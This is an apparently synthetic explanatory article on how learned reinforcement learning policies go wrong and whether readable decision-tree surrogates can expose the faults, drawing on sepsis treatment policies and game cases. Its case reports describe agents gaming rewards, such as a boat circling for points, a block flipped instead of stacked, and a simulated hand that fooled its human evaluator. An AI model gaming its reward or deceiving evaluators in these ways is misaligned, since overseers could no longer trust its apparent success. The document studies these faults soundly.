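# Dangerous and unintended behaviour in learned reinforcement learning policies, and whether interpretable surrogates can catch it

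## Learned policies, how they go wrong, and what a surrogate is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers have trained Go programs, video-game players and robot controllers this way, and in most recent work a neural network chooses the actions. The network can earn high reward in training and still behave in ways its designers did not want. Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning hope to catch these faults before deployment by replacing or supplementing the network with a readable policy, such as a decision tree.

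### States, actions, rewards and policies

Cart-pole, a standard practice problem, illustrates the basic terms. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and the agent must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here with four numbers for the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is one of the agent's choices, here a push to the left or right. After every action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number given by a function the designers wrote beforehand. In a common version, the agent earns one point for each time step the pole stays up, and an episode, one run from start to finish, lasts at most 200 steps.

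The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Many training algorithms count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, an agent that receives the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. It may choose a single action for each state or assign a probability to every action. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the usual definition of expected return, which is the average return over the episodes that the policy produces. A policy's training score is that average in the training situations.

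When a neural network serves as the policy, the rule exists only as a long list of numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small network for cart-pole, with four inputs, 32 hidden units and three outputs (push left, push right, no push). Even this network has 259 adjustable numbers, if every unit has the usual constant term. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the four state numbers and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's outputs are weighted sums of those 32 results. A person could do this arithmetic by hand for one state. To learn how the policy behaves over a range of states, they would have to track which units switch on and off as the state changes, and nothing in training makes any one unit stand for a rule like "the pole leans left, so push left". Networks that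 play video games from the screen often have more than a million weights, and their inputs are pixels, which mean little individually.

A decision tree is the usual readable alternative. Saulières (2025) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that each internal node splits the states into two groups with a yes-or-no test, and each leaf gives an action. To choose an action, one starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer until reaching a leaf. Every path from top to leaf is an if-then rule, and the paths together are the whole policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, obtained a tree with one test and two leaves that earned the full 200 points on a version of cart-pole where the cart also had to travel to the right.

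Whether a person can interpret a policy depends on its size as well as its form. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through it, so a very deep tree may not qualify while a network with a few hidden units may. There is no agreed way to measure interpretability. According to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), the field also has no clear definition of an interpretable policy, although researchers agree that it should concern how people understand a policy's actions from its states.

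### Four kinds of fault

*Reward misspecification* means that the reward function rewards behaviour the designers did not want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of dirt it picks up can raise its score by tipping out its bag and picking up the same dirt again. The fault then produces a high training score, but someone watching the robot during training can see the problem.

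Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained with a correct reward keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that two settings of a network's weights can perform equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of ability. An agent that gets stuck when its view is turned upside down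 has also failed to generalise, but it pursues no goal and tends to do less damage than an agent that competently pursues the wrong one.

A few training situations that distinguish the true goal from a wrong one may not be enough to prevent a policy from learning the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most of training and different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training situations. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of these situations and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it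 can stop at this one. For example, if one situation in a hundred distinguishes the goals, a policy that pursues either goal can score within 0.01 of the best. The theorem shows only that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy; how often it does so depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

A policy can also fail in *rare or hostile situations*. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. Falls this rare barely change the average return, and a tester who runs 10,000 random episodes has roughly a 91 per cent chance of seeing none. The tester would need some 330,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

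An opponent can make normally rare situations come up often. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97 per cent of games. The programs won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore distinguished average-case from worst-case performance, and found that superhuman average performance did not make Go programs safe in the worst case.

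*Instability* is a fault of controllers. A controlled system is stable if, from any start close enough to the target, it settles at the target over time. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a cart-pole network. Both policies had a perfect score of 200, but neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole not fall below a given height, so a pole that sways forever isn't penalised. This could also be classed as reward misspecification, since the reward left out something the designers wanted.

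The omission may not fully explain the behaviour, though. Han and colleagues trained a standard controller with a penalty that grew with the distance from the upright, centred position, and the pole still swayed and the cart did not settle at the centre. This result comes from one simulated task and one simple algorithm, but their argument applies more widely. The return cannot show whether a system is stable, because stability is a property of the system's motion, and a stable controller need not have the best return.

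A policy with a high training score can therefore still have any of the four faults. Reward misspecification and instability usually show in ordinary training episodes, if someone watches closely and knows what to look for. Finding rare failures takes an enormous number of episodes or a deliberate search for bad cases. A misgeneralised goal may not show in training at all, because the policy does exactly what the designers hoped for there, so reading the policy is most useful for this fault.

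### A coin in a corridor

Take a corridor of ten cells, with numbers from 1 at the left end to 10 at the right. The agent starts in any cell from 1 to 9 and can step left, step right or stay. Stepping onto the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All through training the coin lies in cell 10. (Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment on this plan in a video game, CoinRun.) Two policies solve the task, and each fits into a two-line decision tree. The policy "go right" is:

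```
if the agent's cell < 10:               step right
otherwise:                              stay
```

The policy "go to the coin" is:

```
if the agent's cell < the coin's cell:  step right
otherwise:                              step left
```

During training the coin is always in cell 10, so the two tests always give the same result. Starting from cell 1, the agent reaches the coin on its ninth step under either policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9⁸, about 0.43, in both cases, so more training in the same corridor will never favour one policy over the other.

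If the coin is now in cell 3 and the agent starts in cell 6, the agent following "go right" walks to cell 10, stays there and earns a return of 0. Under "go to the coin", it reaches the coin in three steps and earns 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent had started in cell 1, "go right" would have taken it over the coin on its way to the right-hand end, and the tester would have noticed nothing wrong.

A person who reads the trees can spot a problem without having to think of the right test. The tree for "go right" has only one condition, which compares the agent's position with a fixed number and does not involve the coin. A designer who wants the agent to fetch coins can see that this is wrong without knowing where the coins will be in deployment.

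This works only because the state lists the agent's cell and the coin's cell as separate, named quantities. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be no easier to find fault with than a network. For this reason, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, want readable policies to use an object-centric state, which describes the objects in the scene. The reader must also have the tree that describes the policy the designers will deploy.

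### Transparent policies, added explanations and surrogates

A *transparent policy* can be read directly. If it is a decision tree, for example, designers can inspect the same tree that chooses the actions. A *directly trained tree* is one that reinforcement learning produces without a network to imitate. An *explanation added afterwards* gives some information about a network, which still chooses the actions. For example, a saliency map is an image that marks which parts of the input most affect the network's output. A *surrogate* is, in Saulières's words, "an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy". Researchers train this second policy to imitate the network, which is called the *teacher*. Training the surrogate on the actions the teacher chooses is called *distillation*. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates, half of which use decision trees, and 54 on policies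 that are readable by design.

Authors disagree about how to classify surrogates. *ORCAID* (2026) places them among post-hoc explanations, while Qian and colleagues count distillation as an indirect route to an interpretable policy. The practical consequences depend on which policy the designers deploy. If they deploy the surrogate and discard the network, they have a transparent policy, and any fault they read in it is a fault of the system. If they deploy the network, the surrogate is only a description of it, and may show faults the network lacks and miss faults it has.

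Imitating a network can also make a surrogate hard to read. Kohler and colleagues observe that trees often have to be so deep to represent a network's policy that a person can hardly follow them. The inputs can be hard to interpret too. For video games, Qian and colleagues use a network to compress the screen into 16 numbers and then fit the surrogate to those, so their trees contain thresholds on quantities that have no obvious meaning.

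*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines *fidelity* as the extent to which a surrogate's predictions match its teacher's. When the actions are few and distinct, the simplest measure is the share of states in which both policies choose the same action. When an action is a quantity, such as a force, *ORCAID* uses an error such as the mean squared difference between the two policies' actions. Both works distinguish fidelity from performance, which is how well the surrogate does the task when it acts by itself. A surrogate can differ from its teacher in many states without losing any return if the choice hardly matters in those states.

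Fidelity also depends on the states used to measure it. Suppose the teacher in the corridor is a network that really does go to the coin, and someone distils a tree from its training episodes. The teacher steps right in all nine training states, so a tree-learning algorithm has nothing to split on and produces a single leaf, "step right". This surrogate agrees with its teacher in all nine training states, but in only 45 of the 90 ways of placing the agent and the coin in different cells, those with the coin to the agent's right. A teacher that always went right would have yielded the same leaf. A reader of that leaf would suspect a fault in either network, though only the second has one, and perfect fidelity on the training states doesn't help tell them apart.

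## The examples that interpretability papers give, and the argument they support

Papers on interpretable reinforcement learning usually open with a reason not to trust neural networks. Of thirteen papers and surveys from 2018 to 2026, seven name an application where a faulty policy could do harm, five cite failures that other researchers had documented, and four report a fault found in their own experiments. Several do two of these, and three give no particular example. None of the introductions describes harm that a reinforcement learning policy has done in use.

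### Hazards, borrowed failures and faults found at first hand

Four of the seven papers that name a hazard mention self-driving cars. Bastani and colleagues add air traffic control and robots that need a guarantee of stability, *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* adds healthcare, and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) adds industrial robots. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) also considers a system that recommends responses to a cyber attack for a human analyst to approve. Of the other three papers, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* uses medicine as its example, *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses financial trading, and *Value-oriented policy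 distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) uses wind power, where a wrong setting can cost the operator money.

Three of the papers give no particular example and argue in general terms. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) write in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the difficulty of interpreting and checking networks "casts a cloud" over their use in safety-critical applications. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, write that the difficulty of verifying and predicting agents' behaviour often hampers deployment. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, consider networks unsuitable where people require verification and accountability.

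Of the five papers that cite failures reported elsewhere, the 2021 survey does so in general terms, saying that policies may overfit their training environment and be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The other four point to misaligned goals. Three of them cite Langosco and colleagues: *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), and the call for a research community by Kohler and colleagues. The fourth, the 2025 evaluation paper, lists detecting misalignment as one use of interpretability. Quentin Delfosse co-wrote all four, so they are not four independent judgements that the problem is common.

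Authors discovered four of the faults themselves, two of them in versions of Pong. Delfosse and colleagues saw from a decision tree that their agent followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and Bastani and colleagues used a verification program to find a starting position from which their tree could lose a simplified version of the game. Marton and colleagues trained a tree directly on DistShift, a grid world where the agent has to get past lava to a goal. The tree solved the task, but the tests at its nodes showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck.

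Bruninx and colleagues found the remaining fault in a controller for an offshore wind farm. In Belgium, a producer that departs from its scheduled output in a 15-minute period earns money if the departure helps balance the grid and pays if it doesn't. They trained a network on historical data to choose how far the farm should depart from its schedule, then distilled it into an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs. An engineer can plot each effect. One plot showed that the surrogate raised the output setting if the farm had delivered more than scheduled so far in the period, and lowered it if the farm had delivered less.

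The rule makes sense while the farm is deliberately holding back power, because it continues the existing plan. But a farm can also depart from its schedule because the wind forecast was wrong, and the rule would then push it further in the same direction whatever the grid needed. The researchers replaced it with a rule that takes the forecast error into account. The average cost per megawatt of capacity per period was €0.36 with the original surrogate, €0.63 with the version revised with expert advice, and €3.22 with no control. The revision also changed other effects, so the difference between the surrogates does not measure the effect of this rule alone. Someone who chose between them by average cost alone would have kept the one with the undesired rule.

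### The four premises

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* gives the main argument in brief: people can examine a transparent system before deployment to check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations and not on spurious features. For this to catch faults that would otherwise reach deployment, four things have to be true:

1. Learned policies misbehave in ways that matter.
2. Ordinary testing misses the misbehaviour.
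3. A person who reads a readable policy will see it.
4. The policy that the person reads behaves like the policy that the designers deploy.

The hypothetical hazards show how much harm a fault would do, but they don't support any of these premises. The potential harm is a reason to look for faults by whatever method works best. For example, the possibility that a self-driving car could kill a pedestrian is as much a reason to test the car longer as to replace its neural network with a decision tree.

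The failures that interpretability papers borrow from other work show that policies do misbehave, and some also show that a policy can score well despite a fault. Langosco and colleagues' mouse would have passed a test in its training mazes, and they discovered its fault by moving the cheese. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by training opponents against it. Neither group needed a readable policy, so their results are not evidence that reading a policy reveals its faults.

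Evidence that people can find faults by reading trees and plots has to come from the faults that authors found themselves, and it varies in strength. Readers did find the fault in the DistShift tree, but the environment was designed to test for misgeneralisation, so Marton and colleagues knew what kind of fault to expect. The Pong shortcut is better evidence because, according to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had known about it. In the simplified Pong game, a program found the fault, not a reader. The people who read the trees and plots had either made them or were experts working with those who had, and an outsider might have noticed less.

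The premise that these cases support least is that the readable policy matches the deployed one. Marton and colleagues trained their tree directly, so the premise would hold if they deployed that tree. They report that networks trained on DistShift misbehave in the same way, but the tree alone could not have shown this. The wind farm surrogate reproduced about 61 per cent of the variance in its teacher's actions, so the undesired rule may have come from the network or from the attempt to imitate it. Milani and colleagues make the general point that, with a surrogate, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy".

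### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would have designers deploy the readable model itself, which avoids the problem of matching. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where models make predictions and do not control anything, but her point about explanations also applies to surrogate policies. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains, a second model that reproduces a black box's results shows one way the black box might work, which may not be how it does work.

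Rudin's case is strongest if a readable model performs as well as a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether any high-stakes decision really needs a black box, and *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) includes in its list of Rudin and colleagues' principles that the choice between interpretability and accuracy is generally a false dichotomy. But they don't regard the matter as settled for policies, since *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which sets out these principles, lists interpretable reinforcement learning as one of ten grand challenges.

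The best reply to Rudin is that interpretable models sometimes do predict less well than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares the two on a prediction task. The black box ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one with probability 0.917, against 0.900 for the interpretable model. Model-agnostic explanations of the black box also lost little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

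In reinforcement learning, the gap ranges from zero to more than half the return. The table gives average returns for trees that Ringer and Tokic distilled from networks and for trees that Marton and colleagues trained directly. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated running and walking robots, and LavaGap is another grid world with lava.

| Task | Kind of tree | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
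| Cart-pole | distilled | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | distilled | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | distilled | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | distilled | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Cart-pole | directly trained | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | directly trained | 241 | −57 |
| LavaGap | directly trained | 0.760 | 0.953 |

The distilled trees could have up to 1,024 leaves, too many for most people to read, and they still fell far short on the two robot tasks. Ringer and Tokic suspect that even this limit was too low for those tasks. But they pruned the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes. They did well in the grid world but much worse than the network at landing a spacecraft.

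Rudin claims only that designers can usually build a comparable interpretable model with enough work, and these figures don't refute that. Verma and colleagues show what that work may involve. For a car-racing simulator, they specified in advance that the policy should switch between standard feedback controllers, then used a search to find the settings and the conditions for switching. The resulting program scored below the network, but it completed a lap, drove more smoothly and transferred more easily to unseen tracks. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* points out that building an interpretable model that matches a black box takes considerable expertise in the subject. Designers who lack it have to accept a lower return or deploy the network, in which case they still need to know whether a surrogate matches it.

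### Lipton's doubts about the word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that researchers want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and that many papers call a model interpretable without further argument. He also questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. If he is right, it isn't clear what the premise about reading means, or when a policy satisfies it.

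The reinforcement learning papers support his point. Verma and colleagues let their choice of programming language determine what counts as interpretable. Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves in a tree, although they concede that people may find a larger tree more readable if its conditions are easier to understand. Mern and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can understand the cause of its decisions or can predict them. Bruninx and colleagues also require that an expert can justify every decision to the wind farm's operator and the grid operator. By their standard, the original wind farm surrogate was transparent but not interpretable, and its transparency allowed them to find the rule that nobody could justify.

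*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures something narrower, building on Lipton's distinction between working out a single action by hand and reading the whole policy. The researchers rewrote policies as step-by-step programs. They used the running time for one action as a proxy for how hard that action is to work out by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard the whole policy is to read. A decision tree can be large but fast, because choosing an action involves only one path through it. They made about 40,000 policies, and the measurements led to conclusions similar to those of user studies. No single class of policy gave the best combination of interpretability and return across all tasks.

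Neither number measures whether a reader would notice a fault. The misleading single leaf "step right" from the corridor example would score extremely well on both.

A better answer is to state the purpose of reading a policy. In a passage quoted in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), Lipton himself traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's formal objective and its users' real goals. Reward misspecification is such a mismatch. The argument for reading policies needs only evidence that a given kind of reader can find a given kind of fault in a given kind of policy, not a general definition of interpretability. Experiments with people can supply that evidence, but they are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports this in its title, and adds that authors often treat an explanation as obviously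 intuitive because it is short or in plain language.

### Whether thorough testing is enough

Testing might catch misbehaviour without anyone having to read the policy. In the corridor example, the policy "go right" fails in half of the possible placements of the agent and the coin, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten random placements. Testers also run the policy that the designers will deploy, so they don't need to check whether a surrogate matches it. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that complex test cases could have revealed the DistShift fault in a network.

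But the tester has to think of moving the coin. Suppose 20 properties of a scene never changed during training. Varying them one at a time takes 20 tests, but there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and some faults may appear only when several properties change together. A tester can instead vary properties at random, and Marton and colleagues got a tree that solved DistShift by retraining with random positions for the goal and the lava. Random variation covers many combinations, but only of properties that somebody thought to vary.

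Reading a tree helps because it suggests which test to run. If the coin never appears in a tree, that is a reason to test the policy with the coin moved. Delfosse and colleagues checked their reading of the Pong tree by hiding the opponent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for using interpretability in this way, to find root causes, detect faulty mechanisms behind good outputs and predict problems before they arise, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

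Used this way, a surrogate doesn't have to match its teacher perfectly. If it shows a fault that the network doesn't have, the designers lose little by running a test that finds nothing. Missing a fault that the network does have is worse, because the surrogate then gives them no reason to test for it.

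## Case reports of unintended behaviour

A case report details what the designers of one system rewarded, what the system did, and how someone noticed that the behaviour was unintended. The best-known reports concern games and simulated robots. Later ones concern treatment policies learned from hospital records and agents built on language models. In most cases, someone found the fault by watching the agent or comparing its choices with expert knowledge.

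### Games and simulators

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players try to finish a course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and they had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

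The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing its movements to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players and higher than any boat could achieve by completing the course in the normal way.

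This is a clear case of reward misspecification. Judged by benchmark scores alone, the agent would have looked like a superhuman racer, but a short video of it was enough to reveal the problem.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They collected around 60 examples from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, which are conditions a designer can easily forget.

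In a 2019 video by Code Bullet, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It exploited a bug in the physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes how bodies move and collide. Krakovna and colleagues blame the designers' false assumptions about the simulator's physics, and argue that similar assumptions can fail outside simulators. For example, the designers of a traffic system might assume that the routing software has no bugs.

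A readable policy might not have revealed that the robot was sliding. A decision tree for it would contain joint angles and motor commands, and a reader would also have to know how the simulator treats interlocked legs. Watching the robot was easier, but watching can also fail. In another example, a simulated hand trained on human feedback hovered between the camera and the object, and the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

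### The AI Clinician

Researchers train treatment policies on records of what doctors did and what happened to the patients, because they can't let an untested policy learn by trial and error on people. Game-playing agents are easier to study because researchers can watch them for as many episodes as they like.

The most widely discussed example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of both.

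*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that researchers trained the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to assign each block to one of 750 states. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes the remaining steps. Each of the two drugs has five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions. From the records, the researchers estimated the probability that a patient in a given state who receives a given treatment will move to each of the other states. They then computed the policy with the highest expected return in this simulated intensive care unit. The reward was 100 if a patient survived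 for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

The resulting policy is a table with 750 rows, each giving the recommended combination of doses for one patient state. Anyone can look up a recommendation, but the policy is still hard to interpret because each state is a cluster of patients who are similar across many measurements, and it has no simple description such as "low blood pressure, little fluid so far".

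Komorowski and colleagues called the policy's recommendations clinically interpretable. They had trained a second set of models to predict when the policy would give each drug, and listed the patient measurements that mattered most to the predictions. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a list does not explain any individual dose. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the method does not make the policy interpretable for an individual patient.

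The 2018 paper claimed that the policy's estimated value, meaning its expected return, was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. It also claimed that, in a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations.

### Recommendations that worried clinicians

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) appeared a few months before that paper, and three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote it. Using records of 19,275 sepsis patients, it found that learned policies of this kind tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense.

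In the records, almost all very sick patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway, so the algorithm associates aggressive treatment with death. It has hardly any data on very sick patients who went untreated, so it can conclude that a treatment doctors rarely or never tried would work better than the ones with known poor results.

A second policy could decide only when to intubate patients, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

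Jeter and colleagues tried to recreate the AI Clinician before its code was available. They used one-hour time blocks instead of four-hour ones, and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to about 30 per cent mortality, compared with 40 per cent in the records. But when they plotted its recommendations for one patient, it advised no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

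Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics had studied a different model on different patients, and that one trajectory proves nothing about a policy. They also found the example odd, because the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready to treat patients.

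Komorowski and colleagues are right in their reply that this patient is not evidence about the AI Clinician itself, but the case does show that a policy built in a similar way can have a high estimated value and still give advice that alarms doctors. They added that their own policy could only choose treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the recommended action, but in the other 237, nearly a third, at most 5 per cent had.

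### Why hospital records cannot settle whether a policy is safe

The central difficulty is to estimate what would have happened to patients if doctors had followed a policy that they did not follow. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and β(a|s) the probability that the doctors choose it. A patient who passed through states s₁, s₂ and so on, and received treatments a₁, a₂ and so on, has the weight

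w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

The basic estimate of the policy's value is the average, over all patients, of w times the return. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, π is either 0 or 1, so a patient's weight falls to zero if even one treatment they received differs from the policy's recommendation.

Few patients' treatment matches a policy throughout a long series of decisions. If doctors agreed with the policy 70 per cent of the time, independently at each decision, and every stay involved 13 decisions, the average in Gottesman and colleagues' data, the chance of agreement throughout would be 0.7¹³, or about 1 per cent. That would leave 37 of their 3,855 test patients. Only 25 actually had any weight, and they were atypical, with stays averaging 3.7 blocks. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 with any weight.

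The selection can also make a bad policy look good. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never giving either drug appeared to be the best policy. The evaluation gave weight only to patients who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. A similar result in the 2018 AI Clinician paper first made Jeter and colleagues suspicious. They argued that a learned policy could benefit in the same way by disagreeing with doctors about patients who were likely to die, because those deaths would then not count against it.

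Komorowski and colleagues denied that this had happened. Their policy gave more vasopressors on average than doctors did, so it was not simply withholding treatment. But they accepted that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors disagree. This is a serious limitation, because the policy can only do more harm or good than doctors where its treatment differs from theirs.

Their other evidence, that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommendations, also has a problem. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will produce this pattern.

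The choice of states also affects the learned policy. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent. The patient records were the same each time, so at most one of the conflicting recommendations could be best for a given patient.

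More records would produce more matching patients, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that an estimate can still be wrong if doctors relied on information that nobody recorded. They add that a policy may not work at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later. They recommend examining what a policy has learned, and cite interpretable machine learning as a way to do this. A doctor who can see that a policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients has a reason to reject it even without an estimate of how many would die.

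### Testing for known hazards

Researchers can use records to answer the narrower question of how often a policy recommends something that experts already consider dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines this question for the AI Clinician, and several of that system's creators are among the paper's authors. It defines four hazards, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and checks 984,269 decision points for them.

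Doctors made one of four hazardous choices 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times, about 6 per cent fewer. It did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards, and the difference on the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then trained a new version with a penalty for hazardous choices in its reward. This version recommended hazardous choices 18,929 times, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

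These results are evidence that the AI Clinician does not routinely neglect patients with low blood pressure, but they cover only hazards that the experts thought of. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases, mostly in patients who were otherwise less ill, but they may sometimes have had good reasons that the records do not contain.

The study also estimated the original policy's value at 99.5. If survival still counted for 100 and death for −100, this would mean almost no patients would die under the policy, which is hard to believe. The count of hazardous recommendations is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened to the patients.

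### The 2025 study of vasopressin

A larger study, OVISS, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second drug in septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add another, vasopressin. OVISS included more than 14,000 patients and estimated that following the policy would have reduced the odds of death by 19 per cent. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, use the study as a test case for how doctors should read such research.

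The policy recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute rather than 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review. In an earlier clinical trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, so the advice is within the range of what doctors have tried and much less surprising than a recommendation to leave the sickest patients untreated.

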